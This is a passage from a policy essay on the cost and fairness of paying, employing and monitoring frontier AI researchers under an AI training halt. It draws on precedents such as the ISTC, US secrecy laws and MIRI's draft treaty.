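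| $200,000 | Near the top of ordinary federal pay | $400 million | 2.5 days |
| $500,000 | Invented middle case | $1 billion | 6 days |
| $1.5 million | OpenAI's average stock pay | $3 billion | 18 days |

An AI researcher would cost between 55 and 410 times as much as an ISTC participant, or about half that after adjusting for inflation since the late 1990s. The ISTC was cheap because its scientists had poor alternatives.

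The cost of retaining experts depends mostly on the pay needed to keep each person, which depends on how much of the industry has stopped. If only the state project closes, companies will still be hiring, and the government might have to pay $1.5 million or more per person. Under an international halt, the government would compete only with ordinary software jobs and permitted AI work, so $200,000 to $500,000 might be enough. Retention would therefore cost least under an international halt, which is also when it would do the most good.

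The cost of paying AI experts also depends on how many there are. MIRI's draft suggests that only a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier AI, and it cites the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. A headhunter quoted in the article on 华尔街见闻 said about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model. Paying 200 people $1.5 million each would cost $300 million. But headhunters benefit from making their candidates seem rare, and Soviet and American weapons programs depended on many less famous people. At the other extreme, paying $500,000 a year to each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would cost $35 billion a year.

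Researchers also need computing power. The median OpenAI researcher uses AI worth about $576,000 a year at list prices. Giving 2,000 people the same amount would add about $1.15 billion a year, more than their salaries in the middle case. Paying them to do research could therefore cost twice as much as paying them not to work.

### Jobs, leave and secrecy

Safety research is the most obvious alternative work. It would use the researchers' skills, and a halt would require people to inspect data centers and check that nobody was training forbidden models. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the US government's AI teams are typically small and overextended, and that most of the country's AI security experts work outside it. The government could use more such experts, but small teams cannot absorb 2,000 newcomers in a few months.

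Safety work also overlaps with making AI more capable, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Like stockpile stewardship, safety work would keep the staff in practice.

Companies could prepare for a pause by giving each employee a second role to take up if training stops, and by paying more in cash and less in shares. Suppose a researcher receives $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares each year. A halt that cut the share price in half would reduce the value of each year's award by $750,000, so the researcher would have a strong financial reason to oppose the halt even with a guaranteed salary. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first safety policy to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

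Paid leave would help most if only one project or country stopped, because a researcher's secrets would soon go out of date. Under an international halt, the secrets would stay current longer, so the leave might have to last as long as the halt.

Secrecy duties cost less, and American law offers models. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person discovered it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention. These duties discourage people from copying files or publishing methods, but nobody can easily check what a former employee says in private. South Africa's experience suggests that a government should at least explain the rules clearly to everyone who leaves.

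Travel limits, which China already uses for some AI specialists, would address emigration directly but do little about advice over the internet.

### What the draft treaty offers researchers

MIRI's draft devotes much more space to restricting researchers than to supporting them. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in fields close to the forbidden work and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments would also have to stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited research.

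The commentary on these articles mentions the ISTC as a sign that incentives can complement penalties. It also cites the American recruitment of German rocket engineers after 1945 as a precedent for "simply paying them well". But the articles on research create no jobs, salaries or fund for people the treaty puts out of work. The draft offers more to whistleblowers, who would get protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum. It also suggests that governments could compensate the owners of AI chips or buy the chips outright.

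This gap is surprising, because if governments may need to pay a company for moving its chips, they may also need to pay the people who know how to use them. The draft argues that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", which is probably true, but a treaty that ends their jobs makes it harder for them to stay gainfully employed. Its drafters could reply that these people would easily find other work. Most of them likely would, and a fund could concentrate on the few hundred whose knowledge would be most valuable to a secret project.

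### Liberty, fairness and moral hazard

Monitoring would restrict people who have broken no law. A researcher might have to explain a new job to officials from a rival country, and could face punishment for pursuing an idea. The draft suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It acknowledges that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argues that letting a few people control superintelligence would endanger freedom more. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly near. U.S. courts have never settled whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens develop on their own.

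Narrower rules would reduce the harm. A government could monitor a few hundred people for a fixed period, let them appeal to a court, and pay them for the jobs they had to turn down. But it would miss others with useful knowledge, including engineers who aren't on any list.

Voters may find the payments unfair. In 1995 the general American program for displaced workers spent $5,620 for each participant who found a job. Giving a former AI researcher $500,000 a year would cost about 90 times as much, without adjusting for inflation, and many recipients would already be rich. A government could defend the payments as spending on security, as it does with expensive weapons, but this would be much harder if the researchers could have found good jobs anyway.

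A state promise to support anyone who loses a frontier AI job would also create moral hazard, because more people may enter the field and companies may hire staff whom they expect the public to pay for later. Some weapons institutes similarly used American money to recruit young scientists. A government could limit the problem by paying only people who had worked on frontier models before it announced the scheme. Soros's foundation used a similar rule, basing its grants on papers that scientists had already published.

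The timing of an offer also matters, because staff would have less to gain from threats if the government set the terms before the first layoffs. The 16 South Africans who threatened to sell their secrets wanted better severance, and paying them after the threat would have encouraged others to make similar threats.
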